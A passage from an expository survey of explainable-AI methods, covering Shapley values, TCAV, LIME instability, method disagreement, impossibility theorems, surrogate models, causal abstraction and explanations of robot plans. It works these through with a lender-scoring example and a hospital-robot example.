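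Even that version can assign a nonzero value to a fact that played no part in the decision. Suppose another lender gives self-employed applicants one point for each year in business and ignores those years for employees. The reference applicant is self-employed with 2 years in business and gets 2 points. An employee who has run a small business for 6 years gets 0. The Shapley values are −4 for being an employee and +2 for the years in business, although no change to those years would alter this employee's score. The +2 arises because the calculation includes a hypothetical self-employed applicant with 6 years in business, who would get 6 points.

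Amoukou and Brunel (2026) prove in *Regional Explanations* that this can happen with any model made of separate linear pieces, a class that includes many neural networks, even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. They report the same problem for LIME. To address this, they propose dividing the inputs into regions where the model behaves similarly and measuring importance within each region. One could defend the +2 as part of a comparison with a self-employed person, but the years in business would fail the earlier test for a cause of this decision.

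### TCAV

TCAV, short for "Testing with Concept Activation Vectors", lets the person asking choose the concept. If the scientist suspects that redness led to the label "iron-rich", Kim and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Collect pictures of red things and a set of random pictures. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough.
2. Run all of them through the network and record the *activations*, the numbers that one layer passes on to the next.
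3. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations for red pictures from those for random ones. The direction at right angles to its boundary, towards the red side, is the concept activation vector v.
4. Calculate how the score h for "iron-rich" changes when the activations for a picture of a rock move slightly in that direction: S = ∇h · v.

Suppose the layer has only two numbers, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the derivatives of the score for this rock are 2 and −1. Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because S is positive, a slightly "redder" activation would make the label more likely.

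The TCAV score is the share of inputs in a class for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 iron-rich rocks, the score is 0.8. Kim and colleagues count this class-wide summary as an advantage, because explanations of single inputs can contradict each other. But the score is less closely tied to one decision than LIME's coefficients or Shapley values, because the scientist's rock may be one of the other 20. The scientist would need the value of S for that rock, but S is a derivative, so it can be 0 where the network's response to redness has levelled off.

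Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and discard a concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. This check doesn't guarantee that the direction represents the concept it is named after. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, so the direction may represent suits as much as chief executives.

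The researchers also tested TCAV on a task where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were sometimes wrong, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

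In a medical test, a network graded eye disease in diabetics. For the mildest grade, it responded strongly to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and a doctor could plausibly attribute this error to its response to the aneurysms.

### When methods disagree

Different methods can rank the same facts differently, even for the lender's short formula.

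| Method | Income | Debt | Missed payment | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0 | −2 | −3 | Missed payment |
| Removal (replacement by 0) | +5 | −6 | −3 | Debt |
| Shapley values from the reference applicant | +1 | −3 | −2 | Debt |

All nine numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Removal and Shapley values both rank the debt first but put the other two facts in opposite orders.

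Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, investigated how often explanation methods disagree in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees objected when methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed.

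Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on real data. For a network that predicted whether defendants were at high risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs put the same word at the same rank for fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on the features used. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both used superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which used single pixels, had one of 0.001.

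Users had no good way to choose between the explanation methods. In 86% of responses to an online study, users either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This gives users a more consistent picture of the new model but doesn't show which explanation of the original model was right. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) treat agreement between methods as a sign of trustworthiness but warn that all the methods may agree and still be wrong. They therefore want each method to give consistent results on its own first.

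### When LIME disagrees with itself

LIME often explains the same prediction differently each time it is run, because it relies on a random sample of altered copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that weighting the copies made LIME fairly robust to this randomness. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on a single prediction about breast cancer, using 1,000 altered copies and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. According to *Green LIME* (2025), a feature can count for a prediction in one run and against it in the next.

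LIME's explanations vary between runs partly because it samples at random and partly because it selects only a few features, which magnifies small differences. Zhou and colleagues' version, S-LIME, tests whether a new sample would probably lead to the same next feature being selected, and generates more copies if not. The number of copies needs an upper limit because two features may be equally important, in which case no sample can separate them. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes several other repairs. For example, DLIME replaces the random copies with clusters of real data, and OptiLIME searches for a value of σ that balances stability against fit.

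A stable explanation can still fit poorly. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's formulas had a median R² of 0.545, where 1 is a perfect fit, and a fifth scored below 0.5. Grouping numbers into ranges raised R² to 0.620, but the explanations then referred to ranges, such as an age bracket, instead of exact values. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's errors were about 1.2 to 1.6 times as large as those of linear explanations anchored at the input. The paper attributes this to LIME violating a constraint, a problem that more samples can't fix.

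Feature rankings can also change when a model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly related, no ranking can at once reflect each model faithfully, survive retraining and rank every feature. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 datasets they surveyed. In their example of a credit model, the top factor is income in about half of the retrained versions and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half.

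Their theorem is about a feature's overall importance, but the same thing happens with single inputs. In the electrocardiogram study, maps from networks that differed only in their random starting point had an average correlation of 0.52. The maps may still be right, because two networks can reach the same answer in different ways, and a level 2 explanation is about the one that made the decision. But a lender should be careful about telling a customer that income was the main reason if the main reason would be different under next month's version of the model.

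### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) presents the most general objection. It covers methods that are both complete and linear. Complete means that the contributions add up to the difference from the reference output. Linear means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each contribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

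Suppose three lenders treat debt and missed payments identically but give different points for income:

| Lender | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

When an applicant who earns 60,000 is compared with one who earns 40,000, any complete and linear method gives income a contribution of +1 at all three lenders. But earning another 10,000 would leave the applicant's score unchanged at lender A, raise it by half a point at lender B and lower it by a point at lender C. The applicant therefore can't tell from the contribution whether a raise would help.

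Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its present value, and the reference inputs include values outside the range in question. Second, the model could come from a class rich enough to allow any behaviour near the input combined with simple linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

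Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any contribution, some model in the class has both. Now take any rule that uses only the contributions to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "a raise would help" and "a raise would hurt". Its *sensitivity* is its probability of detecting the second behaviour, and its *specificity* is its probability of correctly ruling it out, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states:

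specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, and no rule of this kind can do better on both.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of success, but a method can still succeed in some cases. (Caraker and colleagues mistakenly summarise it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist; SHAP has both.) For example, if a bank knows that its model never penalises higher income, it can rule out lender C. For linear models, most attribution methods answer such questions correctly. The plain derivative also works for sufficiently small changes, where SHAP and integrated gradients can fail.

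The problem also occurs outside contrived models. For a very simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the sign of the contribution differs from the true direction of change at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, varied single features by up to 10% of their range, and compared the networks' behavior with what the methods implied. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Derivatives, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images.

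Many of the questions the theorem covers, such as whether a raise would help, belong to level 3. The contribution of +1 still correctly describes how the two applicants' scores differ. But the theorem also affects the level 2 question of whether a model's output depends on a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A contribution of zero doesn't show that the watermark had no effect, because the effects of different changes can cancel out.

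### Fixing the question first

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. The applicant who wonders about a raise needs only one more run of the program, with an income of 70,000. Harder questions take more runs. The researchers estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of real effects with no false alarms when testing ten pixels of a watermark on a model whose output can't change too abruptly.

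Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, also want researchers to define the problem first. They complain that LIME's inventors never specified which features it should highlight, so importance came to mean whatever LIME highlighted. Their main evidence concerns *suppressor* variables, which improve a prediction without being related to the outcome. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients will all give age some importance. A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with the disease may then reject a sound model.

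Haufe and colleagues conclude that methods that analyze only the model cannot serve purposes such as checking a model against expert knowledge or finding treatments. This is a fair objection to many claims made for these methods, but a weaker one to a level 2 explanation, because the model does use the patient's age, and "We used your age to interpret your blood pressure" would be a good answer.

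Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still disagree about how many of the existing methods to keep. Schuster and Boge defend using different methods for different explanatory goals, while Haufe and colleagues want new methods with a defined standard of correctness. In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) distinguish the evidence a model provides from the meaning people give it. In the lender example, income's contribution of +1 is evidence. It is correct to interpret this as "Your income earned you one point more than our reference applicant's", but it is easily misread as "A higher income would have raised your score", which is false for this applicant.

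## Simplified models and abstractions

Attributions give each feature its own number, so they don't show that a missed payment doubles the weight of a debt. A simpler description of the model can. For an applicant who has missed a payment and earns at least 50,000, the lender's score is 5 − 2d. This leaves out most of the formula but still gives the rejected applicant the correct score of −1. A simplification can answer a question about one decision if it keeps the factors that determined it.

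### Surrogate rules and trees

A *surrogate* is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. To make one, a developer runs the complicated model on many inputs, records its outputs, and trains the simple model to predict those outputs. LIME does this with a linear formula near one input. A *decision tree* does it with a series of yes/no questions, such as these for the lender:

- Has the applicant missed a payment? If so, reject if the debt exceeds 25,000.
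- If not, reject if the debt exceeds 50,000.

To explain one decision, the lender follows the applicant's path through the tree and says, "You have missed a payment, and your debts exceed 25,000." The applicant learns how the two facts together led to the decision, without doing any arithmetic.

This tree is exact for everyone who earns 50,000 or more. Below that, the debt limit depends on income. For example, an applicant with a missed payment can owe up to half their income. A tree that tests one fact at a time can only approximate this in steps, with one limit for incomes between 40,000 and 50,000, another for those between 30,000 and 40,000, and so on. Each extra step makes the tree more accurate but harder to read.

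Schuster and Boge discuss this trade-off, citing a proposal by Søgaard to minimise a weighted sum of the surrogate's size and its disagreement with the original model. The right weights depend on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs a more faithful description, while someone deciding whether to trust a prediction usually needs a simpler one.

### What "valid near this case" means

Suppose the lender uses only one branch of the tree as its explanation: "We reject applicants who have missed a payment and owe more than 25,000." The table compares this rule with the lender's formula for five applicants who have all missed a payment.

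| Income | Debt | Score | Lender | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 30,000 | −1 | Reject | Reject |
| 500,000 | 30,000 | −1 | Reject | Reject |
| 49,000 | 24,800 | −0.06 | Reject | Approve |
| 40,000 | 22,500 | −0.5 | Reject | Approve |
| 40,000 | 30,000 | −2 | Reject | Reject |

People often say that a surrogate is valid near a particular case, but the distance between cases is a poor guide here. The rule works for someone who earns 500,000, which is a long way from the rejected applicant's 60,000, and fails for someone who earns 49,000. What matters is whether the same part of the formula applies. Among applicants who have missed a payment, the rule is exact for any income at or above the ceiling. Below the ceiling, it is wrong for debts between half the applicant's income and 25,000. (It can also fail for applicants who have not missed a payment, because it never rejects them, however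 much they owe.)

The lender could make the rule reliable by stating its range: "This applies to applicants who have missed a payment and earn at least 50,000." With a neural network, a developer can't get this range from a formula and would have to vary the applicant's data, rerun the network, and see where the rule stops matching the network's decisions.

### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks surrogates should not be used for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equal to that model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who can't tell whether it is wrong in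 their own case can't trust it.

Rudin also points out that a surrogate can make the right predictions for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. Similarly, if everyone with a missed payment lived in one district and everyone else lived elsewhere, a surrogate for the lender's formula could use the district instead of the payment record and still give identical decisions. Changing the district on the form and rerunning the formula would expose the mistake, because the score would stay the same.

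Rudin recommends using models that people can understand in the first place. According to Rudin, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful features, and three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposal to forbid black boxes in decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

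Other critics go further and call these explanations "fool's gold" that gives only "ersatz" understanding, according to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), which disagrees with them. Defenders usually reply that all explanations leave something out. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares surrogates to scientific models, which help people understand the world even though they deliberately simplify it. It adds that an interpretable model also simplifies whatever it predicts. Sullivan, in *SIDEs*, accepts that a distortion can be a legitimate idealisation, but finds that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods don't meet the standard for one.

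This reply works for omissions but not for errors. "For anyone who has missed a payment and earns at least 50,000, the score is 5 − 2d" leaves out a lot but is true. So Rudin is mistaken that an explanation must equal the whole model to be faithful, at least when it explains a single decision. But the rule stated without its range gives the applicant who owes 22,500 a false account of the lender's decision. The fact that physicists also simplify doesn't justify this, because physicists who ignore friction usually know when it is small enough to ignore.

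The 90% argument depends on whether anyone knows which cases the rule gets wrong. Suppose the rule mispredicts the lender's decision for 100 of 1,000 applicants, and none of the 100 has both a missed payment and an income of 50,000 or more. Then the rejected applicant can rely on the rule completely. If the lender knows only the overall figure of 90%, Rudin is right that the applicant can't rely on it.

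### Prototypes and clusters

A model can also explain a decision by pointing to a similar case. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, built a model that sorts data into clusters and describes each cluster in two ways. Its *prototype* is the real example that best represents it. Its *subspace* is the set of features that matter for belonging to it. (Shah is the co-author of the three levels of explanation, and Been Kim later led the work on TCAV.)

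The model assumes that members of a cluster tend to copy the prototype's important features. A possible value v of a feature gets this weight:

g(v) = λ(1 + c) if the feature is in the subspace and the prototype has the value v, and λ otherwise

In one demonstration, λ was 1 and c was 50. For an important feature with three possible values, the prototype's value gets a weight of 51 and the other two get 1 each, so the prototype's value has an expected share of about 96% of the cluster. For an unimportant feature, each value has an expected share of a third. The program finds the clusters, prototypes and subspaces together. A single case can also share features with several prototypes, as when a moviegoer shares one person's taste in horror films and another's in action films.

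When Kim, Rudin and Shah applied the model to recipes, one cluster had "Generic Chili Recipe" as its prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as its subspace. For handwritten digits, the subspace could include places without ink. The absence of ink on the left of a 7, where a 9 would have its loop, is a good answer to "Why a 7 and not a 9?"

In a test of the prototypes, 24 people each matched 16 recipes to clusters, seeing only the recipes' ingredients. Half the questions showed each cluster as the ingredients of its prototype, and the other half showed it as a list of top ingredients from an older method. People chose the right cluster 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with lists. They took about as long either way and showed no significant preference, so they seem not to have noticed that the prototypes helped them.

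The participants did not see the subspaces, but explaining a decision probably requires them. If the lender tells the rejected applicant, "We treated you like this person, who earns 70,000, owes 40,000 and has missed a payment," the applicant can't tell which similarity mattered. The subspace would be the features that did, in this case the debt and the missed payment.

It also matters whether the model uses the prototypes. The Bayesian Case Model uses them when it assigns cases to clusters. The lender's formula never compares applicants with each other, so an example someone picks afterwards may help illustrate the decision but did not cause it.

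### Matching a causal model to a network

A surrogate imitates only a model's outputs, so it may compute them differently. *Causal abstraction* also requires the simplified description to match the model's internal computation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) starts with a hypothesis about the steps of a network's calculation, finds places in the network that might carry out those steps, and tests the match by replacing the internal states at those places with states from other inputs.

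Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The guess is that it first calculates S = x + y and then adds z. Call this simple causal model C, call the network N, and let L be the place in the network that supposedly holds S. The guess is right about L if the following is true for all inputs a and a′:

C[S ← a′](a) = N[L ← a′](a)

On the left, the simple model runs on input a, but S has the value it would have for input a′. On the right, the network runs on a, but the activations at L are those it produced for a′. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an *interchange intervention*.

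Let a be (1, 2, 3) and a′ be (4, 5, 6). The simple model takes the inner sum from a′ and z from a, so its output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network also gives 12 after the swap, the guess has passed one test. If L held only x, the network would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the network didn't use L, it would still give 6.

The same test could explain the decision of a lender that had replaced its formula with a neural network that gives the same scores. The guess is that the network calculates a weighted debt, d(1 + m), and subtracts it from the capped income. A developer runs the network on the rejected applicant, but swaps in the activations at L from someone who earns 40,000, owes 20,000 and has missed no payments. The result depends on what L holds:

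| What L holds | Score after the swap |
|---|---|
| The weighted debt | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| The debt alone | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| The whole score | 2 |
| Nothing that the network uses | −1 |

A score of 3 would support the explanation "Your missed payment doubled the weight of your debt" with evidence from inside the network. Attributions can't always provide this kind of evidence. For example, Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which integrated gradients cannot distinguish two parts with different causal roles.

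The equation has to hold for every pair of inputs, so researchers try many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the simple model is an exact abstraction of the network if this accuracy is 100%, and an approximate one if it is lower.

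### An abstraction that holds for some inputs

Rudin's question also applies to approximate abstractions, because a person explaining one decision needs to know whether the abstraction holds for that decision. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to check. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted results, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

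They tried this on a small language model trained to evaluate the logical formula "(A and B) or C". Swaps at one place inside the model worked about 78% of the time, which suggested that the place usually held the final answer. When they sorted the inputs, the group where swaps worked well consisted mainly of cases where "A and B" was false. The answer in those cases is C, so a place that tracks only C looks as though it holds the answer. The overall rate of 78% did not show this clear boundary between inputs, which is similar to the lender's income ceiling.

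The researchers also used this to improve their guess. They added "A and B" to the simple model as a separate step and found another place in the network that matched it almost perfectly.

### How freely an abstraction can be fitted

A network rarely stores a quantity such as the weighted debt in one group of neurons. Researchers therefore use a *mapping*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which may correspond to the quantity. *Distributed alignment search*, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), trains a rotation, a simple kind of linear mapping, to make the swaps succeed.

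Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without that restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations and that some set of activations in each layer leads to each possible output. A flexible enough mapping can itself identify the applicant from the activations, calculate the weighted debt, and choose new activations that produce the desired score, so the swaps succeed even if the network never calculated a weighted debt.

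The researchers then tried this with language models, which had to complete sentences about one person giving something to another with the recipient's name. With non-linear mappings, swaps succeeded 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights. With linear mappings, swaps came close to 100% success only after the models were trained, at roughly the point when they learned the task. The non-linear mappings also failed on sentences containing names that were not in the mappings' training data, so testing on new kinds of input is a useful check.

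A natural response is to allow only linear mappings, although these can also find things that aren't there, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the restriction some support, since it reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly.

A linear mapping can misleadingly connect two unrelated directions in a model's activations, one that separates two kinds of input and another that changes the output. In one language model, researchers found a mapping that made the sex of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow one.

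Their other example is more worrying because the guess was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model does the same, swapping in the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers trained a linear mapping on Llama 3.1 8B that produced such changes. They then deleted the two directions that the mapping used, and the model still got 98.8% of sums right, down from 99.1%. Deleting random directions had about the same effect. The researchers could also make the same carry signal change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

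The deletion test is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use these directions to add. It isn't conclusive, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Not every search succeeds. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used rotations to look for a carry in two versions of a model that added four-digit numbers. On new problems, 1.6% of swaps worked in one version and 12.5% in the other. A failed search like this is evidence against that particular guess at that place in the network. A successful search needs further checks. For the lender's network, a developer could restrict the mapping to rotations, test it on new applicants, and delete the supposed weighted debt to see whether the rejected applicant's score changes.

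### How coarse an explanation should be

Even a perfectly faithful abstraction can be too detailed to understand. Sanneman and Shah had found that explanations with related features grouped by hand struck a good balance between understanding and effort. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) looked for a way to group features automatically and measure this balance.

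They explained reward functions, which assign a value to each situation an agent can be in. Let X be the situation, Y its reward, and Z the group that the explanation puts it in. The *information bottleneck* method chooses the groups that maximise this quantity:

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

I(Y; Z) is how many bits of information the group gives about the reward. I(X; Z) is how many bits it gives about the situation, which the researchers call the explanation's *complexity*. A higher β penalizes complexity more, which produces fewer, larger groups. The researchers also measured *distortion*, the average squared error of the best possible predictions of rewards from the groups.

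For example, suppose a rover can visit four equally likely squares with rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1.

| Groups | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four squares together | 0 bits | 0.82 |
| {1, −1} and {0.8, −0.8} | 1 bit | 0.82 |
| {1, 0.8} and {−0.8, −1} | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| Each square separately | 2 bits | 0 |

The two ways of making two groups are equally complex, but one is useless and the other is nearly perfect. Using four groups doubles the complexity and adds almost nothing over the better two-group version.

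Sanneman and colleagues tested whether distortion and complexity correspond to what people experience. In an online survey, participants saw a five-by-five grid with its squares coloured in one to eight groups. In one version, the squares' rewards decreased smoothly with distance from the best square, and in another they were random. A second survey used rewards for collecting coloured samples. Each survey had usable data from 45 participants.

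Participants ranked features by importance, and the researchers compared their rankings with the true ones. Participants also planned a route, which scored 1 if it was the best possible and 0 if it was the worst. If the best route earned 5, the worst −3 and the participant's 3, the score would be 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. The table gives the rank correlations, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones.

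| Task | Distortion and ranking | Distortion and route | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83* | −0.68* | 0.53* |
| Smooth grid | −0.97* | −0.63* | 0.23 |
| Colours, smooth rewards | −0.47* | Weak | 0.24 |
| Colours, stepped rewards | −0.40* | Weak | 0.18 |

People understood the rewards less well when distortion was higher. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, and reached significance in three of the tasks only when the researchers pooled each survey's data and allowed for differences between participants. The route results in the colour survey may be unreliable because participants had to transfer information from a colour chart to a separate map, and because some found the best route by luck.

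The researchers suggest matching the level of detail to the person. A designer would decide how much workload the person can accept, find the corresponding complexity, and then choose the groups with the least distortion at that complexity. Their results suggest that choosing the wrong groups is a bigger concern than having a few too many.

The experiments were about whole reward functions, so applying their results to a single decision takes some care. For the lender, merging all incomes of 50,000 or more into one group introduces no error, because they all receive 5 points. Merging incomes between 40,000 and 50,000 does introduce errors, but if few applicants have incomes in that range, the average distortion stays low and the method may merge them anyway. The applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 22,500 could then get a wrong explanation, even though the abstraction is very accurate on average.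 Before using the abstraction to explain a decision, the lender should check its distortion for the applicant who asked.

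## Goals, constraints and rewards of agents and robots

A robot makes many decisions in a row, each of which changes the situation for the next, whereas the lender makes one decision about each applicant, determined entirely by the form and the formula. A robot's left turn may look pointless at the junction and make sense only because of a charger or a locked door it will reach ten minutes later, so an explanation of a single turn often has to mention something that hasn't happened yet.

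### A robot that takes the long way

Suppose a hospital robot has to carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward and then park at its dock. It can reach the ward by a steep ramp or a flat corridor.

| Trip | Time | Battery used |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy to ward by the ramp | 4 minutes | 30 points |
| Pharmacy to ward by the corridor | 7 minutes | 20 points |
| Ward to dock | 5 minutes | 25 points |

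A robot delivering medicine has 60% of its battery left and has to reach the dock with at least 10%. It takes the corridor. A nurse waiting for the medicine asks why it didn't take the ramp, which is three minutes faster.

If the robot took the ramp, it would reach the ward with 30% of its battery left but the dock with only 5%, compared with 15% if it took the corridor. It avoids the ramp because of the trip from the ward to the dock, so a heat map of what its camera saw at the junction would not help the nurse understand its choice.

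The *state* is everything about the situation that matters to the decision, here the robot's position, its charge and whether it has delivered the medicine. An *action* changes the state, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. A *planner* is a program that searches for plans, using a description of what each action requires and what it changes.

Other agents follow a policy learned by trial and error, which is called *reinforcement learning*. After each action the agent receives a numerical *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over the long run. A planner's goals and constraints are written down where a program can look them up, but a learned policy may consist only of the parameters of a neural network.

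### Comparing the conditions for two actions

Even if nobody can read a policy, one can record what the robot does. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, used such records to answer questions about robots. Programmers first supply a vocabulary of yes/no statements about the state, such as "the battery is at 65% or more". To answer "Why didn't you take the ramp?", the system goes through these steps:

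1. Collect the states in which the robot takes the ramp.
2. Collect the states similar to the present one in which it takes the corridor.
3. Find a short logical description of each group in the supplied vocabulary.
4. Report the difference between the two descriptions.

The ramp requires a charge of 30 + 25 + 10 = 65%, so the answer would be "I take the ramp when my battery is at 65% or more, and it is at 60%." The method works on hand-written rules and on policies learned by reinforcement learning, including neural networks. But the nurse does not learn that the trip to the dock is the reason for the threshold. If the programmers had left the battery out of the vocabulary, the system could not have given this answer.

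### Trying out the user's alternative

A planner can explain why it chose one action rather than another by testing the alternative, or foil. In *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) let the user replace an action in the plan with another that is possible at that point. The planner then makes a new plan around the replacement, and the user compares the two plans. Borgo and colleagues argue that a plan is justified if it is at least as good as what the user would have done.

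If the nurse forces the ramp into the plan, the planner finds no valid way to finish. If the ward had a charger that adds one point a minute, the best plan with the ramp would be 4 minutes of driving, 5 of charging and 5 more to the dock. The planner could then output, "With the ramp I would have to stop and charge, and the job would take 14 minutes instead of 12." This is a better explanation than "impossible" because it shows the nurse the charging stop.

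It is harder than it sounds to force an action into a plan in the way the user meant. In an example from Borgo and colleagues, two trucks deliver two packages to different places, and the job takes 62 units of time. A user who wants to keep one truck in reserve asks why both packages don't go into the same truck. The user does this by changing one loading action, and the result depends on how the planner handles the change:

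- **Plan again from the start, with the new loading action included somewhere.** The planner swaps the packages and still uses both trucks, which obeys the instruction but ignores the question. Specifying a time window for the action gives the same result.
- **Keep the plan up to that action and replan the rest.** One truck delivers both packages in 104 units.
- **Replan the parts before and after the action separately.** This also gives 104 units.

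The last two differ if one of the drivers starts a long walk away from the trucks. Replanning only the rest then produces a plan that takes 186 units, because everyone still waits for a driver the job no longer needs. Replanning both parts still produces one that takes 104. A user who saw only the 186 would think their idea much worse than it is. Comparing plans explains the planner's choice only if the planner has searched seriously for a good plan that uses the alternative.

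Borgo and colleagues point out that planners can't be expected to find the best plan in problems with times and quantities, so an expert's alternative may be better than the original. In that case, the true answer to "Why didn't you do this?" is that the planner didn't find it. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) develops the approach by treating the user's question as an extra restriction on the planning problem.

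### Correcting the user's picture of the task

The corridor puzzles the nurse because the nurse doesn't know about the 10% rule. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, base their account of explanation on gaps like this one. They object that earlier planners explained a plan only in terms of their own model, which the researchers call a soliloquy, and that this doesn't help anyone who understands the task differently.

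Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π according to model M, and C\*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan π\* is the cheapest in its own model. It needs explaining if it is not the cheapest in the human's model M^H:

C(π\*, M^H) > C\*(M^H)

An explanation is a set of corrections that turns M^H into a new model M̂. It is *complete* if the robot's plan is now the best one:

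C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

The shortest set of corrections that achieves this is a *minimally complete explanation*. Suppose the nurse has never heard of the 10% rule and also thinks that the trip to the dock takes 4 minutes instead of 5. (There is no charger at the ward.)

| What the robot corrects | Ramp plan | Corridor plan | Is the corridor best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 minutes | 11 minutes | No |
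| The time to the dock | 9 minutes | 12 minutes | No |
| The 10% rule | Impossible | 11 minutes | Yes |
| Both | Impossible | 12 minutes | Yes |

The robot should say, "I have to reach the dock with at least 10% of my battery left." It doesn't need to correct the other mistake. An engineer who knows the rule but believes the ramp uses only 20 points would instead need to be told that it uses 30. This agrees with Halpern and Pearl's requirement that an explanation contain something the recipient wasn't sure of.

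A short explanation may fail once the person learns something new. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Its "tuck" action does both. A person who doesn't know this sees the robot pick up a block, tuck its arm and drive off, and wonders why it tucked its arm. "I can't drive unless my arm is tucked" is a minimally complete explanation.

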